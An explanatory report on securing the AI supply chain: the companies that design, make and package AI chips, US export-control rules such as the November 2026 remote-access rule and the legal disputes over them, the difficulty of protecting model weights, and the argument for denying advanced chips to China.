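# Securing the AI supply chain: export controls, chip manufacturing and the protection of model weights

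## How frontier AI is built and where access to it can be cut off

Securing the AI supply chain means controlling who can obtain advanced AI models and the materials needed to build them, chiefly specialised computer chips and the machines that make those chips. A model is a very large set of numbers, stored as a file, that a computer uses to write text, produce code or carry out other tasks. Governments restrict exports of the chips and machines and subsidise domestic factories, while AI companies try to prevent theft of their models.

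*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides the technical inputs to AI into data, algorithms and compute. Compute means both the processing power that trains or runs AI models and the chips that supply it. Building a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, typically takes tens of thousands of advanced chips. Each chip passes through a few companies, and at each handover the supplier could refuse to provide it.

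### From a design to a working chip

Most AI chips descend from the graphics processing unit (GPU), a processor first developed for drawing images that performs many simple calculations at once. The dominant designer is Nvidia, an American company that leaves the manufacturing to others. In August 2026 it reported quarterly revenue of $96.2 billion, $89 billion of it from data centres, according to Semafor's *Nvidia posts blowout quarter amid sustained chip demand* (2026). The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips make up most of the world's AI compute. In Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) they account for about 91% of AI chip citations, though that count comes from an investor's publishing arm and measures reported use by developers and researchers, not sales. Replacing Nvidia is hard but possible. Epoch AI estimates that Google held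 more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, thanks to chips it designed itself. Few other buyers have Google's engineers or money, and a company that designs its own chips still depends on the companies further down the supply chain.

Nobody can lay out billions of transistors by hand. Electronic design automation (EDA) software translates what a chip should do into a layout that a factory can make. Kundojjala, Patel and Wong (2026), in *EDA Market Primer*, report that the designers of every advanced chip use software from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, and put the three companies' combined share at over 85%. The market-research firm TrendForce had a lower forecast for 2025: 32% for Cadence, 30% for Synopsys and 13% for Siemens, or 75% together. Part of the gap may come from Ansys, a simulation-software company that Synopsys bought in 2025 and that Kundojjala and colleagues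 count with it. Chinese developers are working on substitutes, but the brokerage KGI (2025) found them concentrated on manufacturing processes of 10 nanometres and above, without a complete platform, and expected them to displace the American products very slowly. (The nanometre figure names a generation of chipmaking. Smaller means more advanced, although the number no longer measures any part of the chip.)

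The factory then uses lithography machines to print the design with light, layer by layer, onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. The older kind of machine uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The newer kind uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which prints finer patterns in fewer steps. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes EUV machines. The investment site Rallies puts ASML's share of the market for all lithography machines at roughly 90% in *ASML’s Q4 Bookings Double Estimates, Cementing EUV Monopoly with €320–€400M Machines*, but does not show how it reached the figure.

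ASML is probably the hardest supplier in the chain to replace. Sastry and colleagues point out that EUV took several decades and billions of dollars to develop. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 lists 5,100 suppliers and €4.7 billion of research and development in the year. ASML already knew how to build the previous EUV machine, yet the newest one still took almost ten years of work, according to chief executive Christophe Fouquet in the same report. Some analysts argue that chipmakers without EUV could still produce high-end chips by other methods, though much less efficiently. Cutting off EUV may therefore make advanced chips scarce and expensive, but not impossible to produce.

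A foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others, buys these machines and runs the factory. Taiwan's TSMC dominates the business. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026) puts its share of the pure-play foundry market at 75% in the third quarter of 2026, against 6% for Samsung of South Korea and 5% for SMIC of China. That share covers all kinds of chip and depends on how the market is defined. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, expects TSMC to have 44% in 2026 of a wider market that includes companies manufacturing their own designs. TSMC's share of the most advanced AI chips is higher than either figure. Sastry and colleagues credited it with the large majority of them.

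TSMC's rivals have the technology to make advanced chips but far less capacity. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) reports that Intel and Samsung brought 2-nanometre-generation chips to market in the first quarter of 2026, ahead of TSMC. Those chips were processors for laptops and phones, however, and Counterpoint Research still identifies Samsung's yield, the proportion of chips on a wafer that work, as its obstacle to winning advanced orders. Since most of TSMC's advanced factories are in Taiwan, a blockade or war there would leave its customers with few alternatives.

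A fast processor sits idle if data reach it too slowly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a premium form of the DRAM used in ordinary computers, solves this by placing stacks of memory chips beside the processor. S&P Global (2026) reported that demand is so strong that manufacturers have moved capacity from conventional memory to HBM. Three companies share the HBM market. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50%, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18% (rounded figures from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*, 2026).

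Buyers can shift among these three fairly quickly. SK Hynix had 64% a year earlier, but according to TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026), Samsung gained ground by being first to get the newest generation, HBM4, validated for Nvidia's next platform while technical faults delayed SK Hynix. Buyers can't switch to other suppliers as quickly. Counterpoint's research director MS Hwang expects the main new memory factories to begin production only in 2028, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元* (2026). Memory makers also increasingly rely on ASML's EUV lithography machines, so the bottleneck in the Netherlands affects this step as well.

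Packaging joins the processor and its memory into one unit. AI chips need an advanced form of packaging, and the leading process, CoWoS, belongs to TSMC. According to Zeng, TSMC raised its capacity target to 125,000 wafers a month. Counterpoint Research found that demand for advanced packaging still exceeded supply in the third quarter of 2026. A chip designer that found another foundry would still need a company to package the chips.

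### From chips to a model

Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta do much of the work of mounting the finished chips in servers and stacking the servers in racks. One Nvidia NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs, and Nvidia was delivering over 1,000 racks a week in mid-2025, according to Jon Peddie Research. Assembly is one of the easier steps to replace because several companies can do it, but server makers have no alternative source for the chips.

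The racks go into data centres, industrial buildings with their own heavy power supply and cooling. The largest owners are the "hyperscalers", companies that run computing on a global scale. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, though the estimate does not capture every owner. Smaller cloud companies also rent out computing, so a customer refused by one provider can try another unless all providers follow the same rule.

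A developer trains the model in the data centre. The model's weights are numbers that start out random. The training program feeds in a passage of text, the model predicts what comes next, and the program adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Thousands of chips repeat this over an enormous body of data, often for months. Further rounds of training then shape how the model answers questions and performs tasks.

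Epoch AI finds that organizations other than the top developers have a lot of the world's AI compute, although OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole, and the leading companies may have a much larger share within a few years. Most AI development runs on rented chips, according to Sastry and colleagues, so a cloud company can often stop a developer's work as effectively as a chipmaker can. Developers are easier to replace than ASML or TSMC, because several of them build models of similar ability.

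The weights fixed at the end of training are the model, and anyone who holds them can run it and alter it. Running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the model. Sastry and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a single copy might need only a few dozen. Serving millions of customers takes many copies and a great deal of compute, but someone with a narrower purpose can manage with little.

Most users never hold the model's weights. They send requests over the internet to the developer's servers and receive the output, and the developer can close their accounts. Customers can also rent chips over the internet, which export lawyers call remote access. For years, a Chinese company that could not legally buy Nvidia's best processors could still rent time on them abroad, a gap in American controls described in TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

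On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued a rule to narrow that gap. As The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) summarises it, exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips are going to a data centre that will give large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. This requirement does not apply below a threshold equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

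### Three meanings of "secure"

A government that sets out to "secure" this chain may want denial, assurance or protection. Denial means keeping an item out of a rival's hands. Assurance means maintaining the country's own supply if a war closes a sea lane or a foreign government halts exports. Protection means guarding an item, whether a pallet of chips or a file of weights, against theft or tampering. Because so few companies make advanced chips, the United States and its allies can deny them to others, but the loss of one company could leave the allies without chips too.

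Denial can also reduce the income of the suppliers that assurance depends on. According to Tom's Hardware, China bought 33% of the tools ASML sold in 2025, by units, down from 41% in 2024. Chinese chipmakers use these machines to make older generations of chip, but the money helps pay for the research that keeps ASML ahead, and its Western and Asian customers rely on that research. A complete ban on sales would set back China's factories but also cut the budget of the allies' most important toolmaker. ASML's total sales rose by 15.6% in 2025, to €32.7 billion, even as the Chinese share fell, so the company could absorb the change during an AI boom, but it might find that harder in a slump.

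### Why chips are easier to control than weights

Sastry and colleagues developed the current form of the argument that governments can govern AI through its hardware. They credit T. Hwang with an early version in 2018 and base their own on four properties of compute.

Large concentrations of chips are detectable because they need big buildings and a lot of electricity. The chips covered by Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice the average consumption of New York City. Chips are excludable because the owner can disconnect a user, and nobody else can use the capacity that one person is using. They are also quantifiable. Anyone can count them and multiply by their speed, and American export law has its own unit for this, total processing performance. Outsiders can already produce rough totals without inspecting anything, as Epoch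 AI's *AI Chip Sales* does from earnings reports, analysts' estimates and news stories. Finally, very few companies make chips or the machines needed to produce them. ASML sold 300 new lithography systems, which print circuit patterns onto chips, in 2025, few enough for an official to follow each machine.

The fourth property, concentration, has grown stronger since the paper appeared. TSMC's share of the foundry market, as Counterpoint defines it, was 65% in the second quarter of 2024 and has since risen by ten percentage points. Sastry and colleagues note that the concentration could change, and they list other weaknesses in the case for controlling compute. An owner might hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and satellite photographs do not show which models a data centre runs. Better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips, and some dangerous models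 may need little compute. The controls also give their targets a reason to smuggle chips or build a separate industry. To this list one can add that sales totals do not show where any single chip ended up. The case for control is strongest for large clusters and chipmaking machines, and weakest for small shipments.

Weights have almost none of these advantages. When Sastry and colleagues scored the inputs and outputs of training, they rated compute "high" on all four properties. They rated a trained model "low" for detectability and quantifiability, "medium" for excludability, and "high" only for concentration, since few organisations can produce a frontier model. The underlying difficulty is the "copy problem", which means that a copied file works exactly as well as the original, and the owner may not notice the copying because the original stays where it was. Once copies have spread, no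 court order or export rule can bring them all back. The US government faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when it tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

A partial failure of security does more damage with weights than with chips. If smugglers get a thousand chips past customs, the controls still hold back the rest, but a spy who copies the weights once has the entire model and the benefit of all the compute used to train it. Defences for weights therefore have to stop the theft itself, and RAND, an American research institute, has a scale that rates them by how strong an attacker they can withstand. Chip controls still limit what a thief can do afterwards, because running a stolen model for millions of users, or training a successor, takes large numbers of chips.

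These facts have led people to three different policies. Some would deny advanced chips to rivals, especially China, because compute is the one input to AI that a government can physically withhold. Others would sell the chips, reasoning that a rival who builds on American technology stays dependent on it and has less reason to develop its own. A third group sees the race itself as the danger and wants governments to stop racing and agree on limits, which they could verify partly by counting chips.

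## How US export controls on AI chips work

US export controls now bar Chinese companies from buying the best AI chips, but allow them to buy somewhat weaker ones if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grants a licence. Since November 2026, the rules have also limited how much computing power Chinese companies can rent abroad. BIS built up these rules over four years, mostly because companies kept finding legal ways around the previous set.

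### What the law covers

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) gives the president authority to control exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises that authority through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Anyone who wilfully breaks these regulations risks up to 20 years in prison. Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it.

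BIS sorts controlled items into numbered categories. Category 3A090 covers advanced AI chips, and its subcategory 3A090.c covers high-bandwidth memory. Category 4A090 covers the computers and servers that contain such chips. The suffix ".z" on other categories covers other products that contain a controlled chip, so building a chip into a different kind of equipment doesn't exempt it from the rules.

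The rules also sort countries into groups, and Group D:5 contains those under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 countries in the group, while Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) gives the total as 22. Hong Kong counts as part of China, and the chip rules add Macau by name.

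The Entity List restricts exports to particular organisations rather than whole countries. Nobody may ship controlled goods to a listed organisation without a licence. In December 2024 BIS added 140 names, most of them Chinese, according to Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology*. A listed company could still buy through an unlisted subsidiary, so in September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. It then suspended this change from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). Unless BIS has since extended the suspension, the ownership rule applies again.

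US export controls can apply to chips made abroad, including in Taiwan, where TSMC makes most advanced AI chips. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*, American jurisdiction covers American goods wherever they are, and foreign goods with more than a minimum share of American content (the "de minimis" level, generally 25%). The foreign direct product rule adds goods with no American content if the manufacturer made them directly with American software, technology or factory equipment. Because the leading foundries all use American tools and design software, American law covers Nvidia chips made in a Taiwanese factory, as well as sufficiently powerful Chinese-designed chips made there.

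### How the law measures a chip

The regulations need a number that separates an AI chip from a chip for a games console. They use two:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length

Performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip's logic, in square millimetres

A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The factor of 2 counts this as two operations. Manufacturers usually count the same way, so in practice multiplying a chip's stated speed by the bit length gives its TPP. The H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800.

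| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Logic area (mm²) | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | about 2,370 | 814 | 2.9 |
| H100 | 989 | about 15,800 | 814 | 19.4 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 2,250 | about 36,000 | about 1,600 | about 22 |

Many chips can work at several bit lengths, and the highest resulting TPP counts. The bit length usually makes no difference, because a chip that handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones gets the same TPP either way. The B300, a later Blackwell chip, is an exception. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) estimates its TPP at 54,000, 50% higher than the B200's, probably because Nvidia designed it to be especially fast with 4-bit numbers.

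A chip belongs to 3A090.a, the stronger class, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. The weaker class, 3A090.b, covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, as well as chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. The density test exists because a designer could otherwise split one powerful processor into several small ones, each under the TPP limit, and leave the buyer to wire them together.

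BIS set these limits in October 2023, and Nvidia designed the H20 for China to stay below them. Its TPP is about 30 points below 2,400, and its density is just below 3.2. The H100 and the B200 exceed every limit several times over.

### How each rule answered a way round the last

The first chip rule, of 7 October 2022, applied only to chips that both reached the equivalent of 4,800 TPP and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800, which calculated as fast as its A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, so Nvidia could export it to China without a licence. A slower link makes a large cluster less efficient, but much of a chip's value is in its calculating speed.

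BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the data-exchange test and introducing one based on performance density, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes. It had also seen Chinese organisations obtain restricted goods through other countries, so it extended the licence requirement to 43 countries. Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) lists Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates among the additions. A company headquartered in China now needed a licence wherever it took delivery, so it could not avoid the requirement by buying through an office in Singapore.

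Neither TPP nor performance density accounts for memory, so the new measure still did not capture a strength of the H20, whose memory is slightly faster than the original H100's. When a trained model answers questions, memory speed often matters more than calculation speed. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 needed a licence too, and a few months later it agreed to grant such licences.

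Chinese designers of AI chips could still buy high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from South Korea for their own processors. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) controlled this memory as 3A090.c and added controls on more chipmaking tools. The memory control applies to stacks with more than 2 gigabytes per second of bandwidth per square millimetre of area, which covers all HBM in current production. The foreign direct product rule extends it to memory that Samsung and SK Hynix make in South Korea.

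A Chinese company could also design an AI chip, order it from a foreign foundry and hide who it was for. In October 2024 analysts reportedly found a component made by TSMC inside an AI processor from Huawei, the Chinese electronics company. TSMC said it had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. Under this rule, a foundry must presume that any logic chip from its more advanced production lines is a controlled data-centre chip. It can overcome the presumption if BIS has approved the designer or the designer qualifies as "authorised". Otherwise the foundry or an approved packaging company must verify that the finished chip has too few transistors to be a powerful AI processor. The limit is generally 30 billion transistors, compared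 with 80 billion in an H100.

The same month, in its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Earlier rules had required licences for exports to named countries, but this one required them worldwide, with exemptions and caps that depended on a country's tier. The closest allies were almost unrestricted, while most other countries faced limits on quantity. The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. Exporters would have had to comply with most of it from 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025). Industry and allied governments protested, and days before that date the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

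BIS did not formally repeal the Diffusion Rule for another eighteen months, though, which left exporters unsure how much of the older law still applied. Some of it existed only in text that the Diffusion Rule had rewritten. As late as 31 May 2026, BIS had to issue guidance that the 2023 headquarters test remained in force, according to Wise (2026) in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*.

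### The terms for selling the H200 to China

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed that it would refuse any application to send advanced chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for the H200 and its equivalents. A chip qualifies if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies easily, with the same TPP as the H100 and a bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes per second. National Law Review estimates the TPP of AMD's MI325X at 20,919, so it only just qualifies, while the B200 is far too powerful to do so.

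The exporter must certify that customers in the United States have enough of the product and that production for China will not take foundry capacity away from chips for American users, according to the rule's summary in the Federal Register. It must also certify that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chips' performance. Pillsbury notes that testing a sample from each batch is enough. Finally, the exporter must certify that the Chinese recipient has shown that it has physical security and checks its customers, so that outsiders cannot use the chips remotely without permission.

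Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the quantity of that product shipped to customers for use in the United States. If American customers move on to newer chips and stop ordering the H200, the H200 cap stops growing, regardless of Chinese demand.

In December 2025, President Trump announced that the US government would take 25% of the proceeds. In January 2026, he imposed a 25% import tariff on chips of this class. The chips come from Taiwan and must enter the United States for testing before they go to China, so the tariff applies to them. The government probably used an import tariff because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

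### The remote-access rule of November 2026

None of these rules clearly covered remote access to chips, although the business was large enough to affect where in Southeast Asia companies built data centres. BIS responded with an interim final rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" (RIN 0694-AK50), which took effect on 19 November 2026. An interim final rule takes effect before the agency considers comments on it.

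BIS seems to have had little enthusiasm for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes that wording as a sign of a split within the government over whether to issue the rule. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's term for what earlier rules called AI.)

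A new section of the EAR, 744.24, sets the licence requirement for data centres with Chinese customers. It applies if the exporter knows that companies based in Macau or a D:5 country have, or will have, access to more than 12,000,000 TPP in total at the data centre. National Law Review calculates that this is 758 H100s or H200s, 334 B200s, or five of Nvidia's 72-chip B200 racks. The Diffusion Rule would have let a single customer buy more than twice as much every year without a licence.

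The data centre can be anywhere outside the United States, so the new rule applies to one in Germany or Japan if it serves Chinese companies. Some press accounts got this wrong. The summary at the head of Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) says the rule restricts sales to data centres "in arms-embargoed nations", which earlier rules already covered.

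The licence requirement in section 744.24 depends on how much computing power Chinese companies can use, not on the total size of the data centre. Suppose a German operator has a data centre with 20,000 H100s. If it rents 700 of them to Chinese companies, its suppliers need no licence under that section, but if it rents them 800, the next shipment of controlled chips to the data centre needs one.

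An operator can't avoid the limit by dividing its Chinese business between two linked sites, because BIS adds together "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and work as a single pool. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators with several sites to consider separating the capacity that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Large cloud companies routinely connect their data centres, so BIS might count a company's whole foreign network as one. The rule does seem to let a Chinese company rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. That would be good enough for answering users' questions, but training one large model on all of the chips would require the kind of connection that might make BIS count them together.

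#### Who counts as a Chinese customer

BIS judges a customer by the location of its headquarters and its ultimate parent company, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Ireland counts as Chinese. The chip seller is also supposed to find out whether Chinese persons own or control any of the data centre's customers, directly or indirectly. BIS added this check to stop companies from avoiding the controls through restructurings and spin-offs.

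The rule also applies to intermediaries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's preamble to the rule, which extends the requirement to non-Chinese customers that train models for a Chinese company or provide models to one. The second condition could be very broad. A London developer that sells a Chinese firm access to its model might count toward the limit at any foreign data centre it rents.

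"Knowledge" in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. The seller must obtain information about how the data centre checks its own customers, and be able to show it to BIS. If the data centre can't or won't supply enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Even companies that have never dealt with China therefore now have to collect evidence about their customers' customers.

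No ordinary license exception applies. BIS reviews applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial that still governs most sales of advanced chips to China itself.

#### Recommender systems

BIS exempted computing power that serves only a "commercial recommender system", software that ranks or suggests products and content for users of, for example, an online shop or a social network. The seller must report the arrangement, and the exemption excludes any system that generates text, images or other new content. Katten found that BIS contradicts itself, because the rule's text exempts recommender systems but the preamble gives operators that serve them 90 days before they need a licence. Katten recommends that companies confirm the exemption before they rely on it.

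#### Five more countries, and the Emirates

BIS also now requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because it sees an unacceptable risk that someone there will divert them. The requirement applies to any quantity, even if the recipient has no Chinese customers. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries. BIS will consider how well the country's government cooperates on enforcement, among other factors, when it reviews each application.

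Recipients whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States do not need this licence. Their suppliers must instead send BIS a monthly report that includes the parties, product, quantity and TPP, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). An American cloud company in Malaysia therefore has an advantage over a Malaysian one, though WilmerHale points out that section 744.24 has no similar exception for American operators. If the American company rents too much of its capacity to Chinese customers, the licence requirement applies to it too.

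The United Arab Emirates gets separate treatment. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) reports that in July 2026 BIS moved the country into Country Group A:5, a group of close partners, and removed it from two restricted groups. According to Ata's *Major US boost for UAE* (2026), BIS also approved the Emirati government and selected companies to receive AI chips without individual licences. The November rule keeps a licence requirement for the Emirates but exempts transactions in which every party already has approval. Without that requirement, the Emirates might have been free to import chips for anyone, because it had left Group D:4, whose members still need licences.

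#### Chips designed in China and made abroad

The November rule also tightened the foundry rule. Previously, a foundry could often clear an unapproved designer's chip by counting its transistors. It can no longer do so if the designer or its parent company is in one of the restricted country groups or the five newly added countries. Such a designer generally needs BIS approval or must qualify as authorised. The change also affects some friendly countries. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for designers of advanced chips in Israel, who cannot obtain authorised status and need individual approval from BIS.

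#### Data centres that already have Chinese customers

Many of the chips that Chinese companies rent were in place before the rule. An operator that already gave such companies more than the permitted amount has 90 days from 19 November 2026 (until 17 February 2027) to obtain a licence. If it continues without one, it will "face future export restrictions". An operator that passes the limit later also needs permission, even if it bought its chips second-hand and had no part in the original export, because BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer.

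Section 744.24 does not stop a Chinese company from renting computing power in the United States, as National Law Review observes. The rule covers exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, and a chip in a US data centre has undergone none of these. American authorities can at least inspect that data centre and order it to act, which is harder to do with one in Malaysia or Brazil.

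### The dispute over BIS's authority

For many years BIS held that renting out computing power was not an export. It wrote in a January 2009 advisory opinion that the regulations did not cover the service, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider sends its customer only the results of calculations, not goods, software or technology.

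BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend ECRA to technology that foreign adversaries use through the cloud. WilmerHale infers that BIS believed it needed a new statute. The bill had not become law by 18 November 2026, and BIS went ahead without it.

A defender of the rule can reply that BIS is still regulating chips. Section 744.24 requires a licence to ship hardware, depending on how the buyer will use it. Export law has long worked this way for goods that might go into a weapons programme. The EAR also define a transfer within a foreign country as a change in an item's end use or end user. A data centre that takes on a large Chinese tenant has arguably changed both, even though no chip has moved. According to The Vanguard USA, BIS calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls".

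This defence works well for new shipments, but less well for an operator that bought its chips legally, already had Chinese tenants and has changed nothing since. That operator is not shipping anything or changing a use, but BIS still requires it to get a licence to continue. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition the licence would lift. In this case, BIS appears to be licensing a service. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) also interprets the rule as extending licensing to services provided with controlled items.

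The courts may not resolve this quickly. ECRA exempts BIS from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that companies normally use to challenge federal rules. A company could still sue on the ground that BIS had exceeded the powers Congress gave it, or make that argument in its defence if BIS tried to punish it, but a foreign operator that depends on American chips has good reason to avoid either kind of dispute.

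### Was large-scale renting already illegal?

Since 2023 the EAR have required a licence for advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters in China or another D:5 country. In the preamble to the new rule, BIS maintains that this control "is not, and has never been" limited to deliveries to such companies. In its view, the control also covers a foreign data centre if a Chinese company bought the chips, even indirectly, or remotely used more than half of its total computing power. BIS advises companies that have broken the rule under this interpretation to report themselves.

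BIS's current interpretation of the 2023 control matters even to small operators, because that control, unlike section 744.24, has no 12,000,000 TPP threshold. A data centre with 200 H100s, all rented to one Chinese company, is well below the threshold but would be covered under that interpretation.

The wording gives BIS some support. "For" is broader than "to", and if an operator builds a data centre for a single Chinese tenant, the tenant gets nearly everything an owner would. But very few people seem to have read the rule that way at the time. Legal 500 writes that before November 2026 export controls did not bar data centres from offering remote access to customers in restricted countries. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney say more cautiously that the old rules "arguably" did not prevent it, and Morrison Foerster call BIS's statements about past deployments "contestable". BIS's advice of 2009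 and 2014 suggests that it did not regard such rental as an export either, and its support for the Remote Access Security Act would be odd if the law already covered the largest cases. BIS's claim therefore looks weak as an account of what the law meant in 2023, though a court could still accept it as a reading of the words.

The uncertainty itself burdens companies. An operator that rented a whole data centre to a Chinese firm in 2024 has to decide whether to disclose a possible violation, even though its lawyers probably told it the deal was legal. Katten suggests speaking to counsel before disclosing anything.

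Congress could end most of the argument by passing the Remote Access Security Act or by adding similar language to the annual defence authorisation act, which often carries such measures. The fiscal 2026 act did not include the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones. On 1 December 2026 Holland & Knight and Jones Day were still describing the remote-access controls as BIS had written them. BIS may also revise the rule. It is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, about four weeks before operators with existing Chinese customers need licences.

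## The case for denying advanced chips to China

Supporters of denying advanced chips to China argue that how much compute a country has largely determines how good its AI models are and how widely people can use them. They expect that China will not be able to make enough good chips of its own for several years. If the United States and its allies refuse to supply China, they argue, democratic countries will have the best models during those years, which will give them a military advantage and some time to make AI safe. They expect smugglers to get some chips through, but too few to close the gap.

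Its best-known advocate is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude. When the Trump administration moved to allow H200 sales, he said it was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Others who have made similar arguments include Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China.

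### Why compute matters so much

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that nearly matched some of the best American ones and seemed to have cost far less to train. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%, and some people concluded that clever engineering could replace chips. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that they had misunderstood how AI gets cheaper.

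Amodei started from scaling laws, the finding that models improve steadily as developers train them with more compute. In his invented example, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40%, and a $100 million model solves 60%. Every leading developer also keeps finding ways to get the same result for less money. Amodei guessed that the cost of reaching a given level falls about fourfold each year, so DeepSeek's savings were roughly what he expected from any developer. Developers still spend as much as before and use the savings to train better models.

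Suppose one lab can spend $100 million on training and another $10 million, and both learn a trick that halves the cost. They can then do what would once have cost $200 million and $20 million, so the richer lab keeps its tenfold advantage. But a Chinese lab that found a large saving and kept it secret would narrow the gap, although DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, described its methods in a published paper.

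Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that imagines two outcomes of the rivalry with China, adds that developers need chips to serve their users and to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. A country short of chips would therefore find fewer of the efficiency gains that could make up for the shortage. David Feith, who worked on technology at President Trump's National Security Council in 2025, also expects compute to be the decisive factor, though he credits China with world-class engineers and enormous energy resources.

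### A window of a few years

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei put China several years behind the United States in making the best chips in quantity. Anthropic cites an estimate that the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will have only 4% of the total processing performance of Nvidia's. Amodei does not expect the gap to last, and thinks denying China chips can slow it by a few years at most, because after that it will build its own.

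The value of the controls therefore depends heavily on when very capable AI arrives. In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would take millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could not get millions of chips by then, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a while. They might keep their lead, since AI can help to design better AI. But if such systems take until the late 2030s, China may have plenty of chips when they arrive, and the controls will have achieved much less. Amodei says he would refuse to sell China chips even in that case, because it is determined to build its own chip industry anyway and imports would only help it in the meantime.

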